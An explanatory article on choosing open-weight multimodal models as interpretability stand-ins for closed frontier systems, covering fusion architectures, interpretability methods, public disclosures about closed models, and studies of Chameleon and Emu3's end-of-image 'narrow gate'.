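# Choosing open multimodal models as proxies for closed natively multimodal frontier systems

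## How multimodal models work and why interpretability needs stand-ins

A multimodal model is a neural network that handles more than one kind of data, such as text and images, and in many recent systems sound and video too. The most capable ones are closed, meaning that their developers sell access over the internet but don't release the trained parameters, or weights. Other developers publish their weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run these open-weight models and inspect every number they compute.

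Mechanistic interpretability, the research field that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations, depends on that second kind of access. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) assesses which common goals of language-model research a closed model can serve, and concludes that mechanistic interpretability is not one of them. It rates open weights as only "sometimes" enough, because a question about what training did to a model may also require the training data or code. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) describes a resulting split in which frontier laboratories study their own models in private, while academic groups study small open ones and hope that the findings generalise. In such a study, the open model is the proxy and the closed system that researchers want to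 learn about is the target.

### What a transformer does with a sequence

Nearly all of these models are built around a transformer. The software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 100,000 entries. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in a small research model) for each token. From then on, each position in the sequence has its own vector that the model keeps updating, called the residual stream.

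The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two jobs. Attention moves information between positions: each position computes a set of weights over the positions it may look at, which in text means itself and the earlier ones, and takes in a weighted mix of what they hold. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. Neither job overwrites the running vector. Both add to it, so that after three layers, in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, the state at a position is

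h₃ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + (a₃ + m₃)

where h₀ is the starting vector and the a's and m's are the outputs of attention and MLP in each layer. Because the state is a sum, a researcher can ask how much any one component contributed to it. After the last layer the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector for each vocabulary entry. The results, called logits, become probabilities for the next token.

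Any vector of the right length can occupy a position and pass through the layers, whether or not it came from text, so a model can also process images and sound once they are converted into such vectors.

### Four routes for a picture of a dog

Suppose a user sends a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a dog and asks, "What animal is this?" Dividing the photograph into 14-by-14-pixel squares gives a 16-by-16 grid of 256 patches. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and Oxford, used this grid with both a vision encoder and raw pixels, so it is convenient for comparing designs. Fusion designs differ in how they process the patches before the language model receives them and in where they combine the result with the text. *The Evolution of Multimodal Model Architectures* (2024) mainly distinguishes designs that merge the modalities inside the model's layers from those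 that merge them at the input.

A cross-attention model combines image and text inside the language model. A separate vision encoder, usually pretrained on images, turns the patches into feature vectors. These vectors never join the token sequence, which holds only the words of the question. Instead, developers insert extra attention layers between some of the language model's layers. In these extra layers, each text position computes weights over the image features and adds a weighted mix of them to its residual stream. The text positions receive information about the fur and snout only through these layers, and no position in the language model corresponds to the patch showing the snout. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision uses this design.

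An encoder-plus-projector model begins with the same kind of encoder. A small network, the projector, then converts each feature vector to the width of the language model, and the resulting vectors enter the sequence like tokens, with 256 image positions followed by the question. Each image position now has a residual stream, which the language model's ordinary layers process. The position that must produce "dog" receives information from the image positions through attention. Interconnects' *Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo*, a newsletter post on two open releases of 2024, lists the parts of one such model, Ai2's Molmo. A pre-processor crops the picture at several scales, an image encoder turns each crop into vectors, a connector projects these and pools them to reduce their number, and a language model processes the result. The encoder may therefore do much of the work of recognising a dog before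 the language model starts, and a study of the language model alone would miss that work.

A shared-vocabulary model represents an image as discrete tokens. A separately trained tokenizer replaces each region of the image with an integer that identifies an entry in a fixed codebook, and the model looks up a vector for each integer just as it does for a word. The tokenizer loses some detail because a finite codebook cannot record everything in a region. The model is trained to predict image tokens with the same next-token objective it uses for text, so it can also generate them, and a decoder turns them into pixels. Meta's Chameleon is the best-known open example.

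Encoder-free models use neither an image encoder nor a codebook. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels in three colours is 588 numbers. The model multiplies these by a learned matrix to get a vector of the same width as its text embeddings, and puts that vector in the sequence. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained many models of this kind, in which a linear layer was almost the only part specific to images. Image patches could attend to one another in both directions, while text tokens could attend only to earlier positions. Without a separate encoder, the model has to get from raw colour values to the word "dog" in the same layers that process text. This helps interpretability researchers, who can follow the whole path through one residual stream.

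Sound can enter a model by the same routes. Software cuts a recording of a bark into short frames. An audio encoder and projector can turn the frames into vectors, a codec can turn them into discrete tokens, or a small projection can pass them in almost raw. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists Moshi, an open speech model that takes in and produces both text and audio, among the models that use discrete tokens. A model may also combine designs, such as reading images through an encoder and speaking through audio tokens, so a label for the whole model can hide the part that matters to a given study.

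### What "native" can mean

Developers and researchers call many recent systems "natively multimodal", but the phrase conflates three questions: whether developers trained the model on mixed data from the start or joined separately trained parts, whether it has a separate encoder, and whether it can generate images or sound or only text.

Shukor and colleagues define "native" by training alone. A native model is trained from scratch on all modalities at once, with no pretrained language model or vision encoder. It may still have an encoder if the encoder is trained along with the rest, and the 457 models in their study include native ones built that way. An and colleagues define "native" by architecture instead. They exclude designs that connect a pretrained encoder to a frozen language model through a shallow projector, such as LLaVA, an early open vision-language model. They count Qwen3-VL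 and Kimi K2.5, two large Chinese open-weight models, as native, though both have encoders. They classify what a model can output separately, into three categories.

The two definitions do not line up, and a third source makes the tangle worse. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* places Qwen3-VL under late fusion, which it defines as aligning a pretrained encoder with a pretrained language model. Late fusion is precisely what An and colleagues rule out of the native class. "Early fusion" is no safer a term. It can mean raw patches without an encoder (Shukor and colleagues), any merging at the input (the 2024 taxonomy, whose version takes in encoder-plus-projector models), or the presence of images from the beginning of training (the Meta and Oxford study). It is better to put the three questions one at a time, because the answers vary independently:

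| Model | Mixed data from scratch? | Separate vision encoder? | Output beyond text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-fusion models of Shukor and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Late-fusion models of Shukor and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qwen3-VL | No | Yes | No |
| Raw-pixel models in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* | Yes | No | Images |
| Default models in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* | Yes, except for a frozen pretrained encoder | Yes | Images |

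The last two rows are unified models, which both understand and generate images with one language backbone. Being told only that a closed system is "native" answers at most one of the three questions, and the reader has to guess which one. The system's performance won't show which design it uses either. Shukor and colleagues trained models with and without an encoder from scratch, using the same amount of computation, and both kinds reached about the same loss (the error that training minimises). They tested only small models, with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters.

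### Four methods and the access they need

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors. To test whether the residual stream at the image positions encodes the presence of a dog, the researcher collects the vectors from many labelled photographs, fits the probe, and tests it on photographs it has not seen. Success shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A flexible enough probe can also succeed by exploiting accidental patterns in the data, so careful studies fit the same probe to random labels for comparison. Probing requires access to the internal vectors, and Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model whose provider offers it.

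Ablation removes part of a model's computation to test whether the answer depends on it. The researcher sets a component's output to zero or to its average, subtracts one direction from the residual stream, or blocks attention from the end of the question to the 256 image positions. If the model then stops answering "dog", the removed part mattered. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because transformers often carry the same information along several paths. These interventions all change the computation partway through a run, which only someone who runs the model can do.

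Activation patching goes further by copying internal vectors from one run of the model into another. The researcher runs the model on the dog photograph and stores its vectors, then runs it on a photograph of a cat, replacing the vectors at a chosen layer and set of positions with those from the dog run. Researchers usually measure the effect by how much the difference between the logits for "dog" and "cat" changes. A large shift towards "dog" means that the copied vectors carried information the model uses. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where information about the animal's identity passes through the model. The method requires access to both read and change internal states.

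Sparse autoencoders address a different difficulty, that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second network, trained on many vectors h from one place in the model. It expands each vector into a much longer list z that is mostly zeros, then rebuilds an approximation ĥ from that list. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term measures the rebuilding error and the second, weighted by λ, keeps most of z at zero. Researchers then look at which inputs activate each entry of z and try to name it; one entry might respond to both dogs in photographs and the word "dog". The method needs a large supply of internal vectors, and an autoencoder trained on one model's vectors does not simply carry over to another's.

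According to Chlenski and colleagues, a closed system's public interface returns, at best, log-probabilities for a few likely tokens. The difference between the log-probabilities of "dog" and "cat" equals the projection of the model's final normalised vector onto a single direction. Each question therefore yields one number, whereas an open model yields thousands at every position and layer.

### The proxy inference

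Studies of open models that aim to say something about closed ones rest on an argument of this form, though few of them write it out:

1. Mechanism M is present in the open model P.
2. P resembles the target T in the respects on which M depends.
3. So M is probably present in T.

The methods above support the first premise with varying certainty. A probe alone supports it weakly. A sparse autoencoder requires a further inference, because its features might belong to the autoencoder and not to the network it imitates. Barez and colleagues call this the "proxy fidelity problem", using "proxy" for the sparse imitation of a single network. A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder on an open model to learn about a closed one has to infer from the autoencoder to the open model, and then from the open model to the closed one.

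The second premise is the one in dispute, and it contains two unknowns: what M depends on and whether T has it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, describes a trained model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and argues that the field has no settled principles for determining which of these a given mechanism depends on. Even with such principles, an outsider would need the corresponding facts about the target, and developers publish few of them.

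The conclusion also depends on what counts as the same mechanism. Trott distinguishes five ways in which mechanisms in two models can correspond: they do the same job, emerge at the same stage of training, sit at the same depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight or activation space. To test how often these occur together, Trott followed attention heads that look at the immediately preceding token in models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs per size that differed only in random seed. At all four sizes, strong heads of this type tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, but their position in the network varied much more. For the dog example, this suggests that "the answer position collects the animal's identity from the image positions" is more likely to transfer than "it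 does so in layer 15".

The universality hypothesis, which holds that networks that learn similar tasks arrive at similar solutions, gives general support to the second premise. In its weak form, the networks share algorithms and recurring patterns; in its strong form, they share the internal representations themselves. Barez and colleagues find decent support for the weak form in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models. The strong form has less support, most of it from similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile. Whether even the weak form extends from text to images is a separate question. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) includes among its guiding questions whether multimodal models work in fundamentally different ways from text-only ones.

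Results from Chlenski and colleagues give reason for caution about inferring that two models work the same way because they give the same answers. They compared open and closed models on yes-or-no reading questions, without images, and measured how much of the variation in one model's results another model's results could account for. The median between an open and a closed model was 67% for the answers themselves, expressed as log-odds, and 40% for the change in the answer when a sentence of the prompt was deleted. The gap between these figures needs careful reading, because much of the agreement on answers came from both models leaning towards the correct one. Across all eleven models, the two figures came close together once the questions were separated by correct answer. But 40% is modest for models doing the same easy task, and deleting a sentence tests only which inputs matter, which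 models could agree on without sharing a mechanism.

Michaelov and colleagues point out that a closed product may wrap its language model in hidden instructions, filters, search tools and further models, and that its provider can change any of them without notice. A claim that the closed system contains a particular mechanism is therefore about one part of a system that may change by next month. Negative findings transfer even less well. Barez and colleagues warn that failing to find a deceptive circuit in a sparse imitation of a network does not show that the network lacks one, and an open model trained separately by another company is less closely related to the closed model than such an imitation is to its original.

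Nobody outside the developer can fully verify the second premise, so researchers pick proxies that make it plausible. Their choices imply three rules. The first is to match the training design by choosing an open model trained on images and text together from the start if the target is thought to have been trained that way. The second is to choose the strongest and best-studied open model, however it was built, because capability and existing findings are thought to matter more than similar construction. The third is to choose an open model from the target's developer, in the hope that the two share data, code and engineering practices.

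## What is publicly known about the closed systems

Each of these rules relies on facts about the closed system, and outsiders get most of them from three kinds of document. Developers publish system cards or model cards, mainly to report safety tests and benchmark results. Their API documentation lists the inputs a model accepts and the outputs it returns. The EU's AI Act also requires them to publish a summary of training data.

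### OpenAI's GPT models

OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o describes a single network, trained end to end across text, vision and audio, that handles every input and output. This rules out the design of older voice assistants, in which one model transcribes speech, a second writes an answer and a third reads it aloud. The network could still include an image encoder, because developers can train an encoder end to end with the rest of the network.

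OpenAI has published little about the design of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's reference page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists text and images as inputs and text as the only output, with speech generation, transcription and real-time conversation unsupported. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) briefly describes data and training in a section that mentions filtered, diverse datasets and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that teaches the model to reason before it answers. The section does not give the architecture, parameter count or amount of computation, or explain how images enter the model.

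OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) places Astra in the top size band for every modality: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. These bands have no upper limit, so 11 trillion tokens and 100 trillion would fall in the same band, and the balance between modalities can't be worked out from them. The bands are deliberately broad: according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the template asks for sizes only "within broad ranges", and the Commission weighed disclosure against developers' trade secrets.

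Much of the million hours of audio may have reached Astra's network as text. Astra does not accept audio input, and the summary describes its audio data as "represented in part through transcripts" and its video data as represented partly through transcripts, captions or metadata. A researcher who chose an open speech model as a proxy because Astra "was trained on audio" might therefore be matching a feature that Astra lacks.

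OpenAI also states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. This suggests a fresh training run, although a developer that reused an old vision encoder might say the same. Three other closed models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, generated some of Astra's synthetic training data. The summary extends its statements on the types and quantities of data to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle" but does not name those releases, so it is unclear whether they include the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

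### Google's Gemini models

Google has disclosed more about architecture, at least for the previous generation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer. In this design, a learned router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so the model uses only some of its parameters for any one token. Gemini 3 Pro takes in text, images, audio and video and returns text.

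The card also lists images, audio and video in the pretraining data, which makes it unlikely that Google added vision to a finished text model. It does not specify whether they were included from the start of pretraining or added partway through. It also omits the encoders, tokenisation and number of parameters, and its only detail about computation is the type of chip, Google's own TPUs. The training-data summary that Google (2026) published for Gemini 3 Pro describes the audio as recorded and digitised sound, including speech and sound effects, and the video as sequences of frames. This wording suggests that the model learned from sound and pictures themselves, whereas OpenAI's wording suggests training at least partly on text about them.

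Google has since released Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. Argon came out in September 2026, and *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Carbon in October as the company's strongest model. *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, a page from the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists text and images as Argon's inputs and text as its output. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* also list video understanding. The Gemini 3 Pro card attributes part of that model's improvement over earlier Gemini families to changes in architecture. Google evidently changes the design between generations, so the rest of Gemini 3 Pro's design may not carry over, and a mixture-of-experts design in Gemini 4 is only a reasonable guess.

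Gemini Omni is a separate line built to produce video. The May version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) lists text, images, audio and video as inputs and video with sound as the output. It describes a transformer with "native multimodal support" for its inputs, trained on all four kinds of data, with the audio and video captioned at several levels of detail.

### Meta's Muse Spark

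Muse Spark was Meta's first model after the company moved away from the open-weight strategy of its Llama series. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model takes text, images and speech as input and outputs text. The article lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

Meta said that it had reworked its pretraining, architecture and data selection, which makes it less likely that Muse Spark is built like Llama 4. It also said that the new approach matches Llama 4 Maverick, an earlier Meta model, with less than a tenth of the training computation. This efficiency claim does not show how much computation Meta used for Muse Spark in total.

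The table below compares four of these systems. "Not disclosed" means that the developer's documents described above omit the information or, for Muse Spark, that *Life After Llama* reports it as undisclosed.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Omni Flash (May 2026) | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Text, images | Text, images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video | Text, images, speech |
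| Outputs | Text | Text | Video with audio | Text |
| Encoders and tokenisation | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | Not disclosed | Yes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Training data | Text, images, audio and video, all in the top size band; audio and video partly as text | Text, code, images, audio and video in pretraining | Text, images, audio and video | Not disclosed |
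| Parameter count | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Training computation | Not disclosed | TPUs, amount not disclosed | TPUs, amount not disclosed | Total not disclosed |

The row on encoders and tokenisation matters most for choosing a proxy by its fusion design, and it is empty for all four.

### Which network makes the pictures and the speech

A user who asks a chatbot for a drawing can't tell whether the network that processed the request also made the image, or whether a language model wrote a description and passed it to a separate image generator. The difference is large for interpretability. If one network does both, the machinery for making images sits in the same layers that are used to answer questions, and might shape how those layers represent input images. Researchers can study the language model without considering image generation if the generator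 is separate.

Judging by its reference page, GPT-6 Astra works in the second way. The page lists image generation among the tools the model can call, along with web search and a code interpreter, and marks the direct image-generation endpoint as unsupported. OpenAI does not name the model behind the tool there, so it could descend from the same base network as GPT-6 Astra or be unrelated.

Google has used both arrangements. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.0 Flash listed experimental image output for the same model that produced text. Google's *Gemini models*, a 2025 reference page, described a "native audio" variant of Gemini 2.5 Flash that returned both speech and text. That year Google also offered Imagen 4, a stand-alone image generator. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) describes it as a latent diffusion model, which starts from noise in a compressed image space and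 removes the noise step by step.

Google DeepMind's current *Model cards* index has separate entries for Gemini 4 Argon, the image model Nano Banana 2.1, Gemini 3.8 Audio and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. These models could still come from the same base model, since a developer can pretrain one network and then tune copies of it for text, images and speech. If Google does this, the text model's weights might reflect training on image generation.

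Gemini Omni is the hardest case to interpret. According to its card, it "combines Gemini's intelligence with our generative media models", which could describe one network trained on both kinds of task or several networks working in sequence. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* is more specific and describes video output alongside text responses "in a single model". But Google's *Gemini Omni Flash*, a reference page for the same version, lists video as the only output. Product documentation also uses "model" for whatever a customer accesses under one name, which may be several networks. The "single model" description therefore makes a shared network more likely but doesn't confirm one.

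### What outputs can reveal

Outsiders can also try to infer how a closed system works from its outputs, most directly from the pixels of its images. A researcher can generate images with open models whose decoders are known, train a classifier to tell the decoders apart, and apply it to images from the closed system. A confident match would be fair evidence about the system's decoder, the last stage, which turns internal codes into pixels.

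It would be much weaker evidence about anything before that stage. A diffusion decoder can be attached to a network that also answers questions, or it can be part of a stand-alone generator like Imagen 4, and the pixels may look alike in both cases. The classifier also has to choose among the designs it was trained on, even if the closed system uses none of them. Processing after generation can make the traces harder to detect. For example, Google DeepMind applies production filters and an invisible watermark, SynthID, to Gemini Omni's output.

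Behaviour in conversation is even weaker evidence. Suppose a system draws the dog from a user's earlier photograph and keeps the torn left ear. A single network that both processes and generates images would do this, but so would a language model that passes the original photograph and careful instructions to an image tool. Failures are slightly stronger evidence. If the system correctly describes the torn ear in text but repeatedly draws it whole, some information was lost in producing the picture. Even that is equally consistent with a separate generator and a single network that draws badly.

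Pricing is only weak evidence of how images enter a closed model. A provider may charge for an image by the token, and the charge may grow with the image's size, so one could use it to estimate how many positions the image occupies in the sequence. But providers set prices for commercial reasons, and a provider could charge by the patch even for a cross-attention model in which images occupy no positions.

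Outputs can therefore support a moderately strong inference about an image generator's final decoder, but only weak inferences about whether the generator shares a network with the language model. They provide almost no evidence about the fusion design on the input side. A plain statement from the developer, like the one in the GPT-4o system card, is better evidence than any of these tests.

### A target is a set of possible designs

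Google and Meta both call closed models "natively multimodal", but researchers cannot infer the fusion design from the phrase. For example, *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls Google's whole open-weight family natively multimodal, even though some of its models use encoders and the 12-billion-parameter one takes in raw patches and audio.

All four routes for the picture of a dog remain possible for GPT-6 Astra. Even a shared-vocabulary model is possible, although GPT-6 Astra offers only text output, because OpenAI could have trained the network to predict image tokens and then not offered that function to customers. The disclosures on Gemini 3 Pro narrow the possibilities for its training and layers, but they leave the same four routes open.

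The second premise of the proxy inference, that proxy and target are alike where it matters, then becomes a statement about probabilities. Write d for a possible design of the target T, and M for the mechanism found in the proxy. Then

P(M in T) = Σ P(d) × P(M given d)

where the sum runs over all the designs that the disclosures allow. Take an invented example with two designs. Suppose a mechanism has a 90% chance of appearing in an encoder-plus-projector model and a 40% chance in an encoder-free one. A researcher who thinks it 70% likely that the target has an encoder should put the chance of finding the mechanism there at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%. At even odds between the designs it falls to 65%. No published document supports a precise value for P(d), so that part of the calculation is judgement.

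If a mechanism has a 90% chance of being present under either design, it has a 90% chance of being present in the target, however likely each design is. So while developers keep the fusion design secret, a researcher may learn more by repeating a study on two open models with different designs than by guessing which one resembles the target. This assumes that results from open models, most of which are much smaller, hold at the target's scale.

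The targets also have documented differences. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark all accept images and return only text, so researchers can ask how the contents of a photograph reach a written answer in any of them. Questions about how a model processes the sound of a voice apply to Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark, but Astra has no documented audio input. Of the four, only Gemini Omni has advertised outputs that a unified model would match more closely than a model that returns only text.

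## The case for models trained on images and text from the start

The rule of matching the training design is based on the assumption that what a network learns to do with images depends on what it could already do when it first received them. Developers usually build an encoder-plus-projector model by attaching a vision encoder to a language model that has finished its text training. The encoder is often one like CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. The image vectors are therefore already close to language in form, and the layers that receive them already have established ways of processing words. A mechanism found in such a model might result from adding the encoder after text training. If the target learned from images and text together, as Google's disclosures suggest for Gemini 3 Pro, there is less reason to expect the same mechanism in it.

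Most of the existing evidence has this weakness. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier work mainly examined models that output only text or were adapted from language models. *LatentLens* (2026), a study of what image positions encode, still left natively multimodal models for future work.

Researchers who want a jointly trained proxy have mostly used two open models from 2024, Meta's Chameleon and Emu3 from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Researchers were still using both in November 2026, for example in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026).

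### Chameleon and its missing pictures

Chameleon is a shared-vocabulary model. *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), from a later Meta project built on the same design, reports that a learned tokenizer turns a 512-by-512-pixel image into 1,024 tokens, each drawn from a codebook of 8,192 entries. The tokens form a 32-by-32 grid, so each covers about 16 by 16 pixels. Each token takes 13 bits, which shrinks the image from 786,432 bytes of raw colour to 1,664 bytes.

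Chameleon uses one vocabulary of 65,536 tokens for both text and images, including 8,192 image tokens. Meta trained it on about 10 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, which is roughly the lower limit of OpenAI's top size band for GPT-6 Astra's text alone.

The public version of Chameleon does less than its design allows. In June 2024, Meta (2024) released safety-tuned models with 7 and 34 billion parameters under a research-only licence. They accept images and text but return only text, and Meta said it was not releasing the image generation model. Serra and colleagues list Chameleon as generating images, which is true of the design but not of the released models. Meta (2024) labels the larger model as 30 billion parameters on its download page, so "Chameleon-30B" and "Chameleon-34B" in research papers are the same model.

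The important question for interpretability is whether the released network still contains the machinery for generating images. Chern, Su and colleagues (2024) found good evidence in *ANOLE* that it does. They froze all of Chameleon-7B except the part of the output layer that scores image tokens, then tuned that part on 5,859 images for about 30 minutes on eight GPUs. Scoring 8,192 image tokens from a vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 34 million parameters, and they changed fewer than 40 million in total, so the tuning touched little else. Since the resulting model, Anole, could generate images, the frozen layers must already have contained most of what image generation requires.

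Anole has since become a research subject itself. *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025) used it because its training mixed text and images in one sequence and because 1,024 tokens per image is manageable. The same paper criticizes many open models advertised as unified for being able to output text or images but not a mixture of the two.

Researchers should still check Anole before treating it as Chameleon with image generation restored. In *Where Hallucinations Live*, Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured attention from the end of the prompt to image positions in the first eight layers, and found it was five times as strong in Anole as in Chameleon-7B. Anole also answered "yes" to 75% of questions about whether an object was in a picture, compared with 22% for Chameleon. Hegde and colleagues attribute the stronger attention to the tuning for image generation, but Chern and colleagues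 report freezing those layers, and frozen layers should behave identically on identical input. Some other difference, perhaps in the checkpoints or the test set-up, must be involved.

### Emu3

Emu3 follows the same plan but uses finer tokens and adds video. *Emu3* (2024) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on text, images and video. Its tokenizer turns a 512-by-512 image into 4,096 tokens from a codebook of 32,768, so each token covers about 8 by 8 pixels. Pretraining began with text and images in sequences of up to 5,120 tokens, then added video and raised the limit to 131,072. Its developers halved the weight of image and video tokens in the loss to keep them from dominating. The paper's main text doesn't give the total number of training tokens.

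Emu3's basic training format puts the caption before the picture, which teaches the model to generate images from descriptions. For part of the data, the developers put the caption after the picture to teach the model to understand images. They then tuned one version on visual tokens alone for generation and another on text alone for answering questions about images. The public variants that Serra and colleagues considered, Emu3-Gen and Emu3-Chat, are each specialised for one of these tasks. A researcher who wants one Emu3 network that does both has to train it further.

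### Where the words get their information about the picture

Serra and colleagues used Chameleon and Emu3 to test whether training history changes how a model processes an image. They call a model native if it was trained from scratch on text and images, without a pretrained language model or a CLIP-style encoder, and can generate both. The definition that Shukor and colleagues use does not include this output requirement. Serra and colleagues compared the native models with four non-native ones. LLaVA-OneVision and Pixtral output only text, while Janus and VILA-U also generate images but started from pretrained language models.

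The researchers first measured how far apart images and text are in the residual stream. For 10,000 captioned pictures, they computed the cosine similarity between image and text vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median stayed below 0.10 at every layer in Chameleon. It began at about 0.2 in both Emu3 and LLaVA-OneVision, then fell to 0 in Emu3 and rose to 0.5 in LLaVA-OneVision. When a clustering algorithm grouped the vectors, every cluster in Chameleon and Emu3 contained only images or only text, while the other four models had mixed clusters in their late layers.

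If pictures and words stay that far apart, information must cross between them somewhere. To find where, Serra and colleagues gave the models photographs of animals followed by "This animal is a", and measured what share of the text's attention each image position received:

fⱼ = (1/C) × average over heads of Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the attention from text position i to image position j, the sum runs over all text positions, and C scales the shares to add up to 1. All six models place an end-of-image marker after the picture. In Chameleon-7B, this marker received 40 to 50% of the attention in layers 2 to 6 and at least 15 to 20% in the second half of the network. It received more than 30 to 40% after layer 10 in Emu3, but less than 10% in the later layers of LLaVA-OneVision.

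Attention alone does not show that a position holds anything useful. The researchers therefore took the vector at a given position for every photograph, found each photograph's 30 nearest neighbours, and counted how many showed the same kind of animal:

χ = (1/nk) Σᵢ |neighbours of i in the model ∩ photographs of the same class as i|

with n photographs and k = 30. At Chameleon-7B's end-of-image marker χ rose above 0.4, so on average more than 12 of the 30 neighbours were the same animal. With 100 animals in the set, chance would give about 1%. The marker in Emu3 passed 0.25. The ordinary image positions in these two models held such information early on and gradually lost it after about layer 10, whereas in LLaVA-OneVision they stayed above 0.4 throughout. Chameleon's last image token shows why the check was needed: in the middle and final layers it attracted 66 to 86% of the attention,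 yet its χ was near zero.

Serra and colleagues then ran an ablation test on 2,000 examples from each dataset, blocking the text from attending either to the end-of-image marker or to all the image positions before it. VQAv2 is a set of questions about photographs, and the COCO score measures how closely a generated caption matches captions that people wrote.

| Model | VQAv2: intact | Marker blocked | Image positions blocked | COCO: intact | Marker blocked | Image positions blocked |
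|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Chameleon-34B | 0.59 | 0.39 | Not given | 0.47 | 0.01 | Not given |
| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Janus | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| VILA-U | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

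Chameleon-7B almost stops captioning images when it loses one marker position out of more than a thousand positions, and it captions better if it keeps the marker and loses all the others. LLaVA-OneVision is hurt more by losing the other positions than by losing the marker. Serra and colleagues call Chameleon's marker a "narrow gate" through which image information reaches the text.

The evidence for Emu3 is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary describes performance as falling by roughly half across tasks, which is true of captioning. On COCO captions, blocking the marker alone lowers the score by almost half, while blocking all the image positions together lowers it by about a seventh. On VQAv2, however, blocking the marker lowers the score only from 0.57 to 0.48, and blocking the image positions lowers it further. VQAv2 may be a poor test here, because a model can probably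 guess many answers from the question alone. With their image positions blocked, Pixtral and VILA-U can hardly caption a picture but still score 0.37 and 0.39 on VQAv2, which leaves little room between guessing and Emu3's intact score.

Chameleon-7B also seems to have a smaller second channel. Blocking its last image token lowers the COCO score from 0.48 to 0.32, although Serra and colleagues write that no special token except the end-of-image marker matters much. The last image token may carry information that χ doesn't capture. Alternatively, the text tokens may direct unneeded attention to it, in which case blocking it disrupts the model for a reason other than lost image information. The effect almost disappears in Chameleon-34B.

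Activation patching gave the most direct causal evidence. The researchers paired 20 kinds of animal, including the Siberian husky and the proboscis monkey. They patched the marker's vector from one animal's run into the other's and checked which name the model then rated more probable. The answer switched in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and about 75% in Emu3. They also measured the overlap between the full set of next-token probabilities after patching, q, and those for the inserted animal, p, as Σ min(q, p), which is 1 when the two are identical. The overlap peaked at 0.86 in Chameleon and 0.70 in Emu3. The same patch had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

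Other experiments on Chameleon suggest that its image and text representations are not completely separate. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that images and their own captions had more similar vectors in Chameleon-7B than mismatched pairs did. This is compatible with image and text vectors being almost perpendicular overall, because matching pairs can still be slightly closer than the rest. Wu and colleagues also gave the model pictures containing two colours and overwrote the vectors at one colour's patches with a direction computed from English colour words. They could make the model report the new colour. The image positions must therefore pass on usable information, but it could reach the text positions through the end-of-image marker rather than directly.

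Models without a gate also concentrate information in one place before they answer, but that place is in the text. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) traced attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, two encoder-plus-projector models, and found that information collects at the words of the user's instruction before the answer draws on it.

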